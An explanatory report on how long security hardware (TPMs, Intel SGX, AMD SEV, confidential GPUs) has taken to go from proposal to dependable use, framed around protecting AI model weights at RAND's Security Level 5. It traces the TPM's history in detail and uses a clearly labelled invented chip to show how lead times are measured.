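# How long security hardware takes to go from research to dependable use

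## What security hardware does and why its history matters for AI weights

Security hardware is the part of a computer that keeps keys, code or data safe even after an attacker has taken over the software around it. Some of it is small chips that do little more than guard keys. Other kinds are special modes of large processors that isolate a program or a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others) from everyone else with access to the machine. AI developers now have a harder job for such hardware, which is to stop foreign intelligence services from getting their most capable models.

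A developer that wants to keep its best model safe from a top-priority operation by a major state needs to know how many years will pass before it can buy the necessary hardware and rely on it. Sella Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if American national security depended on such protection tomorrow, the country would still be years away from having it. "Years" could mean two or twelve, which would require different plans. Four earlier technologies that went from first proposal to products on sale may provide better evidence: Trusted Platform Modules, Intel SGX, AMD SEV and confidential GPUs.

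### Why encrypting the file does not settle the matter

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they hold its abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want them more than anything else a developer owns. Training takes huge amounts of computing, data and know-how, and reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights skips all of that and needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The developer's monitoring and restrictions do not apply to the stolen copy.

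Encrypting the weights protects them while they are stored on a disk. Of RAND's five security levels, the lowest includes 128-bit storage encryption and the second lowest includes 256-bit.

But to produce an answer, a chip has to multiply the user's input by the model's weights, layer after layer, and it needs the unencrypted weights to do this. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on this problem by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, treats full decryption as a requirement. A mathematical technique called homomorphic encryption could avoid this by letting a computer calculate with numbers while they stay encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI needs, with the largest models now at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters.

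Whenever the model is running, at least one chip holds the weights in readable form. Encryption helps because it reduces what must be guarded from terabytes of data to a short key and the chips that use it, but guarding those is still a hardware problem.

### A server that must prove its state before it receives a key

When a developer stores encrypted weights on a server in a rented data centre, any technician there could copy the disk. The developer keeps the key in a separate key service, which should release it only to a machine in the right state. The service cannot rely on the server's ordinary software to report that state, because malware would send the same report as a clean machine. The proof has to start from something that malware cannot change.

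That starting point is the root of trust, the small piece of hardware whose correct behaviour everything else relies on. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US standards institute NIST, describes a common form of it, a first block of code in read-only memory. The report advises keeping this code as small as possible, and warns that because the code can't be changed, flaws in it may be impossible to patch.

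When the server powers on, this first code calculates a cryptographic hash of the next piece of firmware. A hash is a short fingerprint that comes out different if anything in the firmware changes. The code records the fingerprint and only then passes control on. The next piece does the same for the one after it, up to the operating system and, if the operator wants, the applications. Engineers call this measured boot. The fingerprints go into registers on a security chip, and software can add to these registers but cannot set them to a value of its choosing, because each update mixes the old value into the new one:

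new value = hash(old value, new fingerprint)

A program that starts late therefore cannot erase the record of one that started early. Measured boot is meant to catch malware like LoJax, discovered in August 2018, which lived in the firmware, survived a reinstallation of the operating system and evaded standard virus scans. Measured boot does not by itself stop such code from running, but it records a fingerprint that differs from the expected one.

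An attacker may still take over the operating system after a clean start, so the program that handles the weights runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that keeps code and data secret from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The hardware blocks outside programs from reading the TEE's memory and turns off the debugging tools that would let someone watch the program run.

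Remote attestation connects all this to the key service. It is a signed statement by the hardware, checkable from afar, of what it is and what software it runs. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the exchange goes like this:

1. The program in the TEE opens an encrypted connection to the key service. The traffic passes through ordinary software on the host, which can carry it but cannot read it.
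2. The program creates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one. The public one goes into an attestation document together with the fingerprints of the running code, and the hardware signs the document.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those that the developer has approved.
4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weight key with the fresh public key and sends it back. Only the program in the TEE can open the reply, and only then can it decrypt the weights.

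The whole arrangement depends on the hardware's signing key staying secret. Someone who extracts that key from a genuine chip can sign a false document on their own machine, and the key service will accept it until somebody notices and revokes the key. An approved program keeps its approved fingerprint after researchers find a vulnerability in it, so an attacker can also run the old version unless the developer has removed it from the approved list. An intruder with the right administrator's account can edit the key service's rules. For its two highest security levels, RAND calls for the hardware to generate the weight key inside a TEE and keep it there, which in practice moves the key service into the TEE too.

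Whether the server is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model lists the attackers and attacks that a vendor claims its product can withstand, and those that are out of scope. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, meaning the host machine, the network and the storage. They also quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that aims to make theft from a TEE "not an economically or logically viable attack". That aim is sensible for protecting a bank's customer records, but it is much less reassuring against a state, which does not need to profit from the theft.

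Physical attack is the exclusion that matters most for weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force of security engineers, points out that the commercial threat models for AI chips leave it out. A server may therefore send a valid attestation document while somebody has a probe on its memory wires, and the manufacturer never promised to protect against that.

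Side channels are leaks through timing, power, access patterns or similar traces rather than the intended output. For example, a processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache, which different programs share. A spying program can fill the cache with its own data, wait while the protected program runs, and then time how long it takes to read its data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the protected program used. If those parts depended on a secret, the spy learns something about the secret without touching protected memory. Fast processors make this worse because they guess what a program will do next and read data ahead of time. Bartock and colleagues explain how these speculative reads can leave traces of data that the spy isn't allowed to see. The feasibility of side-channel attacks was among the points on which the 32 experts RAND interviewed differed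 most.

### What the four technologies protect, and from whom

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small, separate device that creates keys and stores them, along with other small secrets and the fingerprints from measured boot. It protects these from malicious software on the same machine. A TPM can help prove a server's state, but it cannot protect weights in use because it does not protect the memory that running programs use.

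An enclave, as in Intel SGX, is a TEE for part of one program. It protects that part from all the other software on the machine, including the operating system, and from insiders who run the platform. The program's developers have to build the enclave into the program, and they are responsible for what they let in and out of it.

AMD SEV and Intel TDX protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, from the cloud operator's software and from other customers on the same hardware. Customers can move existing programs into it without rewriting them. However, the protected area also includes the virtual machine's operating system, which gives attackers more code in which to look for flaws.

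A confidential GPU extends the protection to the accelerator, the chip that does most of the arithmetic for an AI model. It receives encrypted weights and user data, decrypts them only in its own memory, and encrypts the results before they leave, so software on the host machine cannot read any of it. In many set-ups it needs a second TEE on the main processor to pass the data along. Thiergart and colleagues note that even Nvidia's Blackwell generation depends on one to isolate memory and verify code.

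Three of these four belong to what the industry calls confidential computing, which protects data while it is being used. RAND introduces it only at its fourth security level, with the qualifier "when available". Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step for weight security, but RAND said the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

### Security Level 5 and the attacker it assumes

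RAND's scheme defines each security level by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs. Level 3 should stop crime syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 4 should stop the standard operations of leading state groups, which can mount more than a hundred such operations a year. Security Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which are aimed at the handful of targets such a state wants most.

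Thiergart and colleagues adopt RAND's term and assume that such an operation has the equivalent of about 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public research, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The attackers can also use the state's infrastructure and the access it has built up over decades. If 1,000 people worked for three years, that would be 3,000 person-years of work against one developer. The budget somewhat understates the threat because, as RAND points out, states reuse their attack tools, so the next operation costs them far less than the first.

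SL5 hardware has to resist physical attack, so a product that excludes such attacks from its threat model is not enough. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection wherever secrets exist in readable form, including the accelerator's computing cores and memory as well as the root of trust. This protection is one of several parts still missing.

The word "plausibly" matters in the definition because nobody can run the full attack as a test, and experts disagree about what would be enough. Some experts RAND consulted thought the level 3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder a top state. RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not yet possible and would most likely require help from the national security community.

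Software could catch up quickly once a developer decided to act, but hardware could not. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features take years to develop and must be in a chip's design before tape-out, when the design goes off for manufacture and its circuits can no longer be changed cheaply. They also warn that customers cannot gain influence over a chip maker's plans after the fact. Their task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to, with 2028 or 2029 as the goal. Six months is a reasonable time to install existing hardware but far too short to design new hardware.

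### Why past lead times are evidence, and why they are weak evidence

One way to estimate how long a new piece of security hardware will take is to list the steps, guess the length of each and add them up. The other is to look up how long comparable hardware took. This second method uses a base rate, which is how often or how fast something has happened in comparable past cases. Here, the base rate comes from lead times, the years between two stated milestones in a technology's life, such as the first public proposal and the first chip on sale.

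A base rate drawn from the dates of past projects is valuable because it includes delays nobody planned for, whether or not anyone can explain them afterwards. A list of steps rarely includes a failed version that goes back to design, or operating system support that arrives two years after the chip.

There is also good reason to think that future cases will resemble past ones, because a new protection for AI chips has to go through the same stages. It must be designed, taped out, manufactured, supported by software, and backed by a cloud provider or other seller. Outside researchers then try to break it. This last stage is hard to hurry, because a feature that nobody has seriously attacked has not earned much trust, however well designed it is.

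Still, four technologies is a very small sample, so one unusual case can shift the average by years. The sample is also biased because it includes only technologies that reached the market. Designs that companies dropped have no finishing date, and leaving them out makes the typical wait look shorter than it was. The four are not independent either, since the designers of confidential GPUs could build on protected processors that other companies had already made. Some of the parts that SL5 lacks will have the same head start, and others will not.

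Money may speed up the development of security hardware for AI chips. The customers are rich and in a hurry, and a chip maker that once treated security as a minor feature may now put a large team on it. It is hard to know in advance how much that will help. More engineers can shorten the design phase, but they do much less to shorten manufacturing or the time outsiders need to find flaws.

The difference in threat models is the most serious weakness, in my view of the evidence the one that should worry a planner most.

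## Setting the dates that a lead time is measured between

Anyone measuring a lead time has to choose a starting date and decide what counts as finished. The second choice matters because a chip can do everything its maker promised and still offer little protection against a foreign intelligence service. Vendors' histories help little because they date products by their launch. Intel's *Security Development History*, for example, lists the launch of SGX under 2010–2017 but gives no date from which customers could rely on it.

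### Seven milestones and how to date them

Two people working separately should arrive at the same dates for the same product. These tests should get them close.

1. Earlier academic research starts with the oldest published paper that the designers cite for their central idea. General work on cryptography or computer security doesn't count.
2. The proposal is the first public paper, specification or vendor announcement that describes the particular design. An outsider should be able to recognise the later product from it, so a company's promise to improve security is too vague.
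3. First silicon is the date on which customers could first buy a chip containing the feature, even if no software could use it yet. Samples lent to partners don't count.
4. General availability is the date on which ordinary customers could use the feature with supported software, outside any preview. The earliest release notice from the vendor or a cloud provider settles it.
5. The first core break is the day researchers publish an attack that defeats the main promise of the hardware itself. To apply the test, assume a fully updated chip running a flawless program, and ask whether the attack still works.
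6. The repaired design arrives when customers can get something that stops the attack, whether a firmware update or a new chip. Advice to programmers on how to work around the flaw is not a repair.
7. Dependable use begins when a product completes two years of general availability without an unrepaired core break, judged against a stated threat model. If an attack becomes public before the repair is ready, the two years start again once customers can get the repair. If both come out on the same day, the count continues.

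Some products have not reached the later milestones. These are censored cases, for which the record gives only a minimum lead time.

Chip engineers use "first silicon" differently, to mean the first samples back from the factory. Those samples can arrive more than two years before anyone can buy the chip, so a date from an engineer's talk may not match a date from a price list.

### What fills the years before customers can use a chip

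Work on a processor starts with architecture, when engineers decide which blocks the chip will have and how they fit together. In logic design, they turn this plan into code that describes what the circuits do. In verification, which overlaps with the design work, they look for errors in that code, much of the time by simulation. In Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people on chip projects, verification took about half of project time and most projects were behind schedule.

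At tape-out, the design goes to the factory, which needs a photomask, a kind of stencil, for each layer of the chip. The most advanced chips have more than 60 layers. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) put the price of a set of masks for the newest manufacturing process at around $40 million.

The first samples of a chip seldom work properly. Only 5% of the chip projects in the 2026 survey got a working design at the first attempt, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to Siemens EDA. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives a historical figure of around 30%, but the survey changed its recruitment method in 2024, so the longer decline is less certain than the recent one. Even if every block of a chip passes its own tests, the product can fail when the hardware, firmware and security functions first run together. Siemens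 EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes this as a growing problem, which should particularly worry designers of security hardware because a feature like memory encryption affects most of the chip.

Correcting an error means making some new masks, running more wafers through the factory and packaging the results. SemiAnalysis estimates that each round takes a few months. Firmware developers have to get the chip to start and switch its features on, and operating system developers have to add support for them. Cloud companies then run their own trials. Large customers move from a few dozen chips in a test rack to a few thousand running their real software, according to TechSpot. The chip's designers have no access to that software, so they can't find problems with it in advance.

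Mike Clark, who led the design of AMD's Zen processors, said that work began in 2012 and took five years to reach production (Cutress, 2021, *AnandTech Interviews Mike Clark, AMD’s Chief Architect of Zen*). The first samples ran only when very cold. In Stratechery's *An Interview with AMD CEO Lisa Su About Solving Hard Problems*, Su also describes a cycle of five years or sometimes longer. Both figures come from one company. Zen was also a completely new design, so a modest revision should take less time.

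Intel spent much of the development of its Ice Lake server chip correcting the design. According to SemiAnalysis, Intel probably began preparing masks in early 2018 and powered on the first samples that December. The chip went through six revisions, launched in April 2021 and reached volume only in the second half of that year, about three and a half years after the design was supposedly ready. Intel first powered on its successor, Sapphire Rapids, in June 2020 and was still revising it two years later.

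Intel was unusually slow. SemiAnalysis says Nvidia often takes less than a year for the same work. The dates for Rubin, the successor to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, fit that. TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms next-gen Rubin AI GPUs with HBM4 are in the fab* reports that the chips were at the factory by Nvidia's August 2025 earnings call, with volume production planned for the second half of 2026.

These times may shrink. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes design teams under immense pressure to cut validation from years to months. AI tools may help them. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants report using AI beyond trials, but only 9.0% call it broadly integrated.

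### Why a late feature waits for another chip

Correction rounds repair existing circuits, often with new masks for only some of the layers, so they can't add a feature that the designers left out. A memory encryption engine needs space on the chip and a path to the memory controller, and engineers would have to re-verify everything it affects.

The deadline for changing a processor's structure comes well before tape-out. Clark explained that each decision about that structure affects later ones. He said that a year before the first tape-out, his team can already see that some early decisions were bad, but it is too late to redo them. This is why Thiergart and colleagues tell AI developers to approach chip makers during the architecture phase.

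After that, the feature has to wait for a later product. AMD revises a processor core in 12 to 18 months and redesigns it from the ground up about every three years. Suppose a ground-up design takes five years and a new one starts every three. A feature requested just before a design starts would then take about five years to reach a chip, while one requested just after would take nearly eight.

Nvidia's plan to upgrade its accelerators every year shortens the wait for the next design to start, but not the time each design takes to develop. When King and Savov (2024) reported the plan in *Nvidia says next-gen AI platform Rubin to come in 2026*, Rubin was already in development, two years before its planned release. Companies can release a chip every year because they work on several generations at once. Su said in AnandTech's *Making AMD Tick* that AMD's engineers work at least three to four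 years ahead.

### Dependable against whom

A product can reach dependable use against the attacks in its vendor's threat model but never reach it against a state with physical access to the machine. TEE.fail, an attack that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published in October 2025, illustrates this difference.

The researchers put a small device between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Encrypting the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that this let them build a dictionary matching encrypted values to readable ones. SecurityWeek reported that the attack works on Intel TDX and on SEV-SNP, the current version of AMD SEV. The attack also compromised Nvidia's GPU attestation, because it relies on those processors.

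Neither AMD nor Intel treated this as a failure of its product. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no repair, since physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel kept to its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. It says its encryption gives limited secrecy against attackers with physical access and does not stop them from altering data or replaying old data. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel could not repair the encryption engine with an update to the processor's internal code, so any repair would need new chips.

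Bruce Schneier, a security expert, doesn't accept this defence. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), he argues that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. The vendors are right about what they promised, but many people want the product for the protection Schneier describes. Customers who rent a machine in someone else's building usually choose a protected one because strangers can touch it.

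The practical solution is to keep two counts, one for each threat model. Under the vendor's threat model, TEE.fail is not a core break, so the two-year period continues. For a developer worried about a state with access to the building, it is an unrepaired core break, and the affected products have no date of dependable use.

A vendor may count its hardware as dependable even while it leaks information to attackers who never touch the machine. SNPeek, a research toolkit, lets a malicious host collect side-channel traces from AMD's confidential virtual machines. In its own document titled *SNPeek*, AMD classed these leaks as known and out of scope, and pointed to protections in its newer Zen 5 processors.

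A fix does not show that the vendor had promised protection against the attack. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that needs physical access and falls outside the threat model, yet AMD began releasing fixes for it in December 2025. The safest rule is to classify attacks by the threat model in force at general availability, which also prevents a vendor from changing the classification by narrowing its promise after an attack.

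Fabricked, a 2026 attack on SEV-SNP, meets both criteria for a core break. Tom's Hardware reported that malicious motherboard firmware can skip two steps that lock the chip's memory-routing settings, which lets the attacker read protected memory. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted.

### One invented chip and its three lead times

Plover is an invented server processor that promises to keep a virtual machine's memory secret from the cloud operator.

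| Milestone | Date | Years after proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier academic research | March 2008 | 4 before |
| Proposal | March 2012 | 0 |
| First silicon | March 2016 | 4 |
| General availability | March 2018 | 6 |
| First core break | September 2019 | 7.5 |
| Repaired design | September 2022 | 10.5 |
| Dependable use, vendor's threat model | September 2024 | 12.5 |
| Dependable use, state with physical access | not reached by October 2026 | more than 14.5 |

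Operating system support and a long cloud preview take two years after first silicon. Eighteen months into general availability, researchers show that a malicious host can read the protected memory. Firmware can't repair the flaw, so customers wait three years for a new chip, which then needs another two years for operating system support and a preview.

The vendor can accurately say that Plover took two years, counting from first silicon to general availability. Counting from the proposal instead gives six years. A cautious customer had to wait twelve and a half years from the proposal to rely on the chip, or sixteen and a half from the research paper. Without the core break, Plover would have reached dependable use in March 2020, eight years after its proposal.

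People often quote lead times without naming the milestones they measured between. A two-year figure for one product then looks like progress next to a twelve-year figure for another, even if they cover different stages. For a part that SL5 still lacks, the right starting point depends on how developed the part already is. The planner can count from the proposal if a vendor has already published a design, but if there is only a research paper, the estimate also needs to include the years before a proposal.

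### How much two quiet years prove

The two-year threshold is a convention, and the results depend on it. With a one-year threshold, Plover would have passed in March 2019, six months before researchers broke it. With a three-year threshold, it would have passed in September 2025, a year later than in the table.

A period without reported flaws may also mean that nobody looked for them. Google's security teams deliberately searched for flaws in AMD's secure processor, the small separate processor that runs SEV's firmware. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) lists flaws in both SEV and SEV-SNP, including one that leaked the launch secrets of a deactivated virtual machine. An accelerator that only a few large companies can buy may go years without that kind of examination, so two years without a reported flaw are better evidence of security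 for a chip that any university laboratory can afford.

State attackers do not publish what they find, so the attacker that SL5 assumes may know of a core break long before it is made public. Even if a repair comes out on the same day as the published attack, a state could have been using the flaw since the chip went on sale. Published attacks can also make the date of dependable use too late, since some work only under laboratory conditions, but a state can afford a laboratory. The date is therefore the earliest that the public record allows, and against a state the true wait may be longer.

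## Trusted Platform Modules, from the 1999 alliance to Windows 11

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is the oldest and simplest of the four technologies. In less than two years, it went from a public draft to a chip in a laptop that anyone could buy. Customers then waited almost five more years for a version of Windows that made real use of the chip, and Microsoft did not require a TPM to run Windows until 2021.

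### Registers, sealing and quotes

A TPM does not inspect the machine it sits in. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Introduction and brief technical overview* (2003), a presentation by the industry body that maintains the standard, it is a passive device that stores the measurements other parts of the computer send it. These go into platform configuration registers, which follow the hashing rule behind measured boot. A register typically starts at zero when the computer powers on. If the firmware reports a fingerprint m₁ for the boot loader, and the boot loader then reports m₂ for the operating system, the register changes twice:

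r₁ = hash(0, m₁)

r₂ = hash(r₁, m₂)

If malware replaces the boot loader, r₁ changes. To hide this, the malware would have to find another report that brings the register back to the approved r₂, which is infeasible if the hash function is secure. The register holds only the final value, so the computer also keeps a log of the individual reports. Anyone with the log can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches the register.

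Sealing ties a secret to a particular register value. Disk encryption is the usual example:

1. When the owner turns on encryption, the operating system sends the disk key to the TPM and names the register values under which the chip may release it.
2. The TPM encrypts the key and the condition together, using a storage key that never leaves the chip. The computer saves this package on its disk, since the TPM has very little memory of its own.
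3. At the next start, the boot software hands the package back to the TPM.
4. The TPM decrypts the package internally and compares the condition with its current registers. It returns the disk key only if they match.

A thief who moves the disk to another computer doesn't have the right TPM, and one who starts the laptop from a USB stick changes the registers.

A quote is the TPM's form of remote attestation. A server sends a random number, and the TPM signs that number together with its register values. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying a quote made before the machine was infected. Each TPM has a unique endorsement key, but using it for every signature would let websites track the computer, so the chip creates separate keys for signing quotes.

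A TPM does not protect data while the main processor computes on it. The TPM can encrypt only small amounts of data, so it has to release the disk key to the processor, which keeps it in ordinary memory. In 2008, researchers at Princeton University recovered disk keys from the memory of computers that had just lost power. A key that encrypts a model's weights would be just as exposed once the TPM had released it.

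### Dating the first specification and the first chip

The idea of a small protected computer inside a larger one was already familiar in the 1990s. Bennet Yee's 1994 thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Using Secure Coprocessors*, worked out many of its uses. IBM sold a coprocessor card, the 4758, designed to resist attackers with direct access to the hardware. The 4758 was the first device to pass Level 4, the highest level, of the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. The TPM's designers gave up most of that physical protection to keep the added cost to about a dollar per PC.

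Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft announced the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance on 11 October 1999. Their press release, which Metzger (1999) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance Invites Companies to Join*, promised a specification proposal by the second half of 2000. It listed areas the companies were investigating, such as secure storage and checks on the operating system, but described no design, so it doesn't count as the proposal. *Study on the Impact of Trusted Computing on Identity and Identity Management*, by the European research network FIDIS, dates the first public draft to August 2000. That makes August 2000 a better starting date than the announcement.

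The alliance published version 1.0 of the finished TPM specification on 30 January 2001, as Bekker (2001) reported that day in *IBM, Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform*. *Trusted Computing* (Ozer, 2003) gives the date as September 2001, but the list of documents in the FIDIS study shows that the alliance published a separate specification that month, for fitting a TPM into a PC. FIDIS dates the TPM specification itself to February.

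Sources differ on when the first TPM chip appeared. Spooner (2005), in *Chip-Based Security Finds New IT Niches*, traced TPMs back to 1999, while Arthur and Challener's *History of the TPM*, a book chapter by two engineers who worked on the specification, starts with a "widely deployed" version released in 2003. Announcements from the time point to 2002. IBM (2002) put its ThinkPad T30 laptop on sale on 8 May and advertised select models as the first to conform to version 1.1. On 23 July, Atmel (2002) announced that its TPM, priced at $5 in volume, was already shipping in the T30. The first chip therefore dates from May 2002, or July at the latest if the models containing it went on sale after the others.

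The 1999 date belongs to an IBM security chip that predates the specification. By 2003, other manufacturers were selling TPMs built to version 1.1b, a revision of the specification. The Trusted Computing Group dates that revision to 22 February 2002, while FIDIS dates it to May 2002.

IBM had already been selling PCs with a similar chip for almost three years, which helps explain why the TPM arrived so quickly. Network World's *Trusted PCs* reported that it had sold more than 4 million of these PCs. Even so, IBM missed its January 2001 plan to ship compliant machines that year. A part with no predecessor on the market should take longer than the 21 months between the TPM's draft and its first sale.

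### Why the chips sat unused

In April 2003, more than two years after version 1.0, only IBM had brought compliant products to market, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor. Hewlett-Packard had a desktop PC on sale by July. Companies could now buy the hardware but could do little with it.

The biggest gap was in operating system support. Ozer explained that the specification still had no guidelines for operating systems, so the TPM could attest to a computer's state only until the end of start-up. No company sold a network product that could request a quote from a PC and check it. IBM's researchers released a Linux driver in January 2003 (LinuxDevices, *IBM explains Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) security chip*, 2003), but most office PCs ran Windows.

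Microsoft was working on a security system called Palladium, which needed a chip much like the TPM. The company hoped to support version 1.2 rather than 1.1, but would not tell Tech Monitor why. *Trusted Computing Encryption Chip Updated* (Hachman, 2003) reports that the alliance's successor released version 1.2 on 5 November 2003 and expected the first chips in the first half of 2004. Palladium had been delayed from 2004 to 2006 or later. Companies that bought a TPM in 2002 were therefore waiting for Windows support that would require a newer TPM.

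Chip makers had also built incompatible products. One of the designers recalled in the Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025) that five or six vendors each had their own interface, and that getting these competitors to agree on one was his biggest challenge in the early years. Until they did, each chip needed its own driver. To save money on the chip, the designers had also moved much of the work into software, and *History of the TPM* admits that this made the specification hard to read. By 2005, Dell, Toshiba and others were selling PCs with TPMs, but a vice president at the PC maker Gateway described the available software to Spooner as "cryptic at best".

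Many people opposed "trusted computing" because they feared that Microsoft would use it to block competitors' programs, stop them from copying their own CDs or cancel their software licences remotely. The chip's supporters denied this, and IBM published a point-by-point rebuttal. The fear had some basis, since a system that can prove to its owner which software it runs can also prove it to a film studio. The Trusted Computing Group responded by requiring that owners opt in before a TPM's features became active. This was a reasonable concession, but it meant that someone had to find the chip in each new PC and turn it on.

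The alliance's voting rule is a weaker explanation. Its steering committee had to be unanimous, so one company could block a decision. Tom's Hardware's *Staying In Control With Trusted Platform Modules* claims that any of the 200 members had a veto and that the alliance failed because of it. It also dates the change of organisation to 2004, a year late. Jim Ward of IBM, who chaired the new group, told Tech Monitor in 2003 that the veto belonged to the steering committee and rarely caused an impasse. Ward had an interest in playing the problem down, but he spoke at the time and his account is more precise.

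The Trusted Computing Group replaced the alliance on 8 April 2003 (Fisher, 2003, *Trusted Computing Group Forms*). Its board could decide by a two-thirds majority, and members had to license relevant patents on reasonable terms. Most TPMs still went unused for years afterwards, so the earlier veto cannot be the main cause of the disuse, and a lack of software fits the timing much better.

### Disk encryption and government buyers

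Microsoft abandoned most of Palladium, but Windows Vista came with BitLocker, a disk encryption program that seals its key to the TPM's registers. Businesses could get Vista from November 2006 and everyone else from 30 January 2007. BitLocker gave companies a practical reason to turn the chip on, because encryption could protect the data on a lost laptop.

Government buyers moved slightly earlier. In March 2006 the US Army bought laptops with version 1.2 TPMs. Its chief technology officer for enterprise systems told Nextgov (*Army requires security hardware for all PCs*, 2006) that the Army had not fully integrated the chips with software but wanted the hardware in place first. In July 2007 the US Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) extended the requirement to all new computers for which a TPM was available. Officials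 who bought such a computer without a TPM had to justify the purchase in writing. According to the memo, the requirement was meant to prepare for encryption products still to come.

Under these rules, computers gained TPMs faster than organisations began to use the chips. Trusted Computing Group's *Enterprise Security*, a paper from about 2008, counted more than 100 million PCs with a TPM and acknowledged that many organisations were not using it. Many IT managers knew the chip was there but did not know what to do with it.

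Shipment figures also suggest that the chip spread more slowly than its designers remember. *History of the TPM* says it was difficult by 2005 to find a commercial PC without one, but the research firm IDC estimated that only about 20 million TPMs shipped that year, when manufacturers sold roughly 200 million PCs of all kinds. TPMs were common in business laptops by then but not in computers generally. IBM had TPMs in two server models by August 2005, but *History of the TPM* dates their wider arrival in servers, the machines that matter for model weights, to around 2008.

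### The second design and the Windows 11 requirement

Around 2005, cryptographers published the first significant attack on SHA-1, the hash function that TPMs used for their registers. The attack did not work against the way the TPM used SHA-1, but attacks usually improve, and version 1.2 had SHA-1 built in throughout. The Trusted Computing Group began work on a version that could switch to another hash function.

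That small change turned into a complete redesign. The early engineers had packed the TPM's data structures tightly so that the chip could encrypt each one in a single step. One designer recalled having about three bits to spare, so longer hashes did not fit. The group had to change how the chip encrypted its data, and it also chose to replace the rules for passwords and permissions. It published the TPM 2.0 specification in 2014, about nine years after it saw the need. In the meantime, the old design had become an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889, in May 2009, according to the Trusted Computing Group. TPM 2.0 became an ISO standard in 2015.

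The group took nine years to replace a component that nobody had broken in practice. A working attack would have given it a stronger reason to hurry, and it could have settled for a smaller change. But the delay shows how much a designer's early assumptions can slow later changes, even on a $5 chip.

Microsoft required TPM 2.0 in most new Windows 10 PCs from July 2016. Windows 11, released on 5 October 2021, extended the requirement to older computers whose owners wanted to upgrade. Many of those owners already had a TPM without knowing it. Joe Pennisi, president of the Trusted Computing Group, explains in *Protecting your devices for 25 years and beyond* that some TPMs are separate chips, while others are built into another chip or run as firmware on the main processor. He says over two billion devices have a TPM. TPMs share a set of commands but vary greatly in how well they resist attack.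 Windows 11 accepts a firmware TPM, which saves the cost of a separate chip but lacks the tamper resistance of the best separate chips.

### Attacks from 2010 to 2025

*History of the TPM* says that the standard covers software attacks. Immunity to physical attack was explicitly not a goal, though manufacturers could offer it as an extra.

In February 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, an American hardware researcher, showed that he could defeat that extra protection. After about six months of work, he could open an Infineon TPM and read secrets from its internal circuits. The attack needed laboratory equipment and worked on one chip at a time. It defeated Infineon's tamper resistance but not the protection that the standard promised. The attacker that Security Level 5 assumes could easily spare six months of one person's work.

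ROCA, published in October 2017, broke a core function of the TPM, the generation of secure keys. Researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that Infineon's software generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern. Anyone who had the public key, which people normally share freely, could calculate the private one without touching the computer. For common key lengths, this took a lot of computing, but a state could afford it. The flaw affected TPMs in PCs from many makers and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The faulty code had been in products since at least 2012. Infineon's firmware update stopped chips from generating more weak keys, but owners had to replace the keys they already had.

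In November 2019, Daniel Moghimi and colleagues published TPM-Fail, a side-channel attack on Intel's firmware TPM and a separate TPM chip from STMicroelectronics. Both took slightly different amounts of time to sign a message depending on secret values, so the researchers could calculate the private signing key by timing many signatures. In one test over a network, this took about five hours. A TPM is supposed to keep private keys from ever leaving it, but the attack recovered them using only software. Both manufacturers issued firmware updates, Intel on the day of publication.

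Official evaluations did not prevent these failures. The STMicroelectronics chip and many of the products that ROCA affected had security certificates. Evaluation is also slow. NIAP (2005), the American programme for such certificates, completed its evaluation of Atmel's first TPM in April 2005, almost three years after that chip went on sale.

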